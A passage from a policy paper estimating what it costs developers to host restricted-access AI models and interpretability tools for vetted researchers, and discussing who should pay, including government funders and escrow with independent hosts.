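Open access costs a developer almost nothing because existing platforms host the files. The organisations that Carter and Butchello studied had to pay for computing, lawyers and staff to check users. A hosted tool also needs a programming interface and someone to maintain it.

For a rough estimate, suppose a developer gets 50 applications a year and spends three hours on each at $80 an hour, for a total of $12,000. Running a small model all year on one data-centre chip at $1.80 an hour, the 2024 price quoted earlier, adds about $15,800. If 20 researchers use the service, the total is roughly $1,400 each, not counting lawyers or software.

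The 400-billion-parameter model would need about 16 chips, costing about $252,000 a year. Running it only ten hours a week would cut that to about $15,000, so researchers could book sessions or submit code to run overnight.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a secure platform and suggest that usage fees could help cover its running costs. Fees would work poorly for an interpretability tool with 20 users, because each would have to pay a large share and students might stop using it. Carter and Butchello propose that research funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access rules. NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* names the US National Science Foundation and NIH among the government funders that should support such platforms.

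A developer that restricts a tool should normally pay for the review and hosting. Otherwise it could restrict whatever it liked and leave researchers to pay. But a service that depends on one company's budget can disappear, as Goodfire's did. The developer could reduce this risk by depositing the unfiltered file with an independent host and paying several years' costs in advance. If the developer lost interest or went out of business, the host could keep answering requests and carrying out the reviews on schedule.
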